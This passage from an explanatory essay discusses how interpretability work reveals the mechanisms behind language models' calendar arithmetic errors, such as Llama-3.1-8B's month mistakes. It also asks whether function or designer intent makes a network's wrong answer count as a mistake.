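Knowing the mechanism also helps predict untested answers. If the model adds first and converts afterwards, questions that run past December should be harder, because only they need the conversion. Most of the model's errors on intervals of up to a year were on these questions. A tester might also look for hidden exceptions, such as a component that makes the answer 5 whenever a number reaches 57. If she finds none, she can be more confident about sums she hasn't tried, but only to the extent that her explanation covers the whole computation.

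Everyday categories may be harder to find inside a model than sums. In *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026) compared the internal states that two language models produced for different kinds of sentence. The states clearly differed between sentences about computer science and sentences about Shakespeare, but hardly differed between hateful tweets and other tweets. The comparison used only 100 sentences of each type and averaged over the whole internal state, so it could have missed a small part of the state that marks the difference.

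### Can a mechanism show which answers are mistakes?

Llama-3.1-8B often gets the month wrong when asked about long intervals, such as which month is twenty months after October. When Feucht and colleagues copied its internal state from such questions into addition problems, the correct sum (here 10 + 20 = 30) appeared in 63% of cases. A natural interpretation is that the model added correctly but made a mistake converting 30 to June.

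The experiment shows where the error occurred, which the answer alone could not show, but it doesn't supply the standard that makes it an error. The weights didn't supply that standard either for the network that answered 28 to 19 + 19.

One answer appeals to function, as Dretske and Millikan do for the frog. On this view, a part of a network malfunctions when it fails to do what training preserved it for. Training plausibly kept the 28 neurons because sums helped the model predict many kinds of text, and kept the later stage because it turned those sums into months. If so, the later stage malfunctions when the model gives a wrong month.

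This gives a standard that does not depend on anyone's opinion of the particular answer, but it has awkward consequences. Training rewards a model for matching its text, so reproducing a common error in that text would count as success. Kripke's problem of finitude also applies, because training involves only a limited range of numbers. The standard also depends on the network's history. If a second network had the same weights by chance, it would have the same mechanism and give the same wrong months, but nothing in it would be malfunctioning.

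The other answer is based on what the makers intended. They wanted the model to answer correctly, so the wrong month is a mistake regardless of what training rewarded. This reasoning applies less well to the model's parts, because no engineer designed the 28 neurons or decided that the model should work out months by ordinary addition.

For questions about the calendar, the two answers usually agree, and anyone who asked the question would agree with them. The restaurant's classifier is less straightforward. An engineer who inspected it might discover that it responds to dogs and ignores disturbance, and so predict its verdicts on Derek and Bill. But either feature would have worked equally well in training, so the appeal to function would not establish which one the classifier was supposed to detect, and the owner might never have decided between them.
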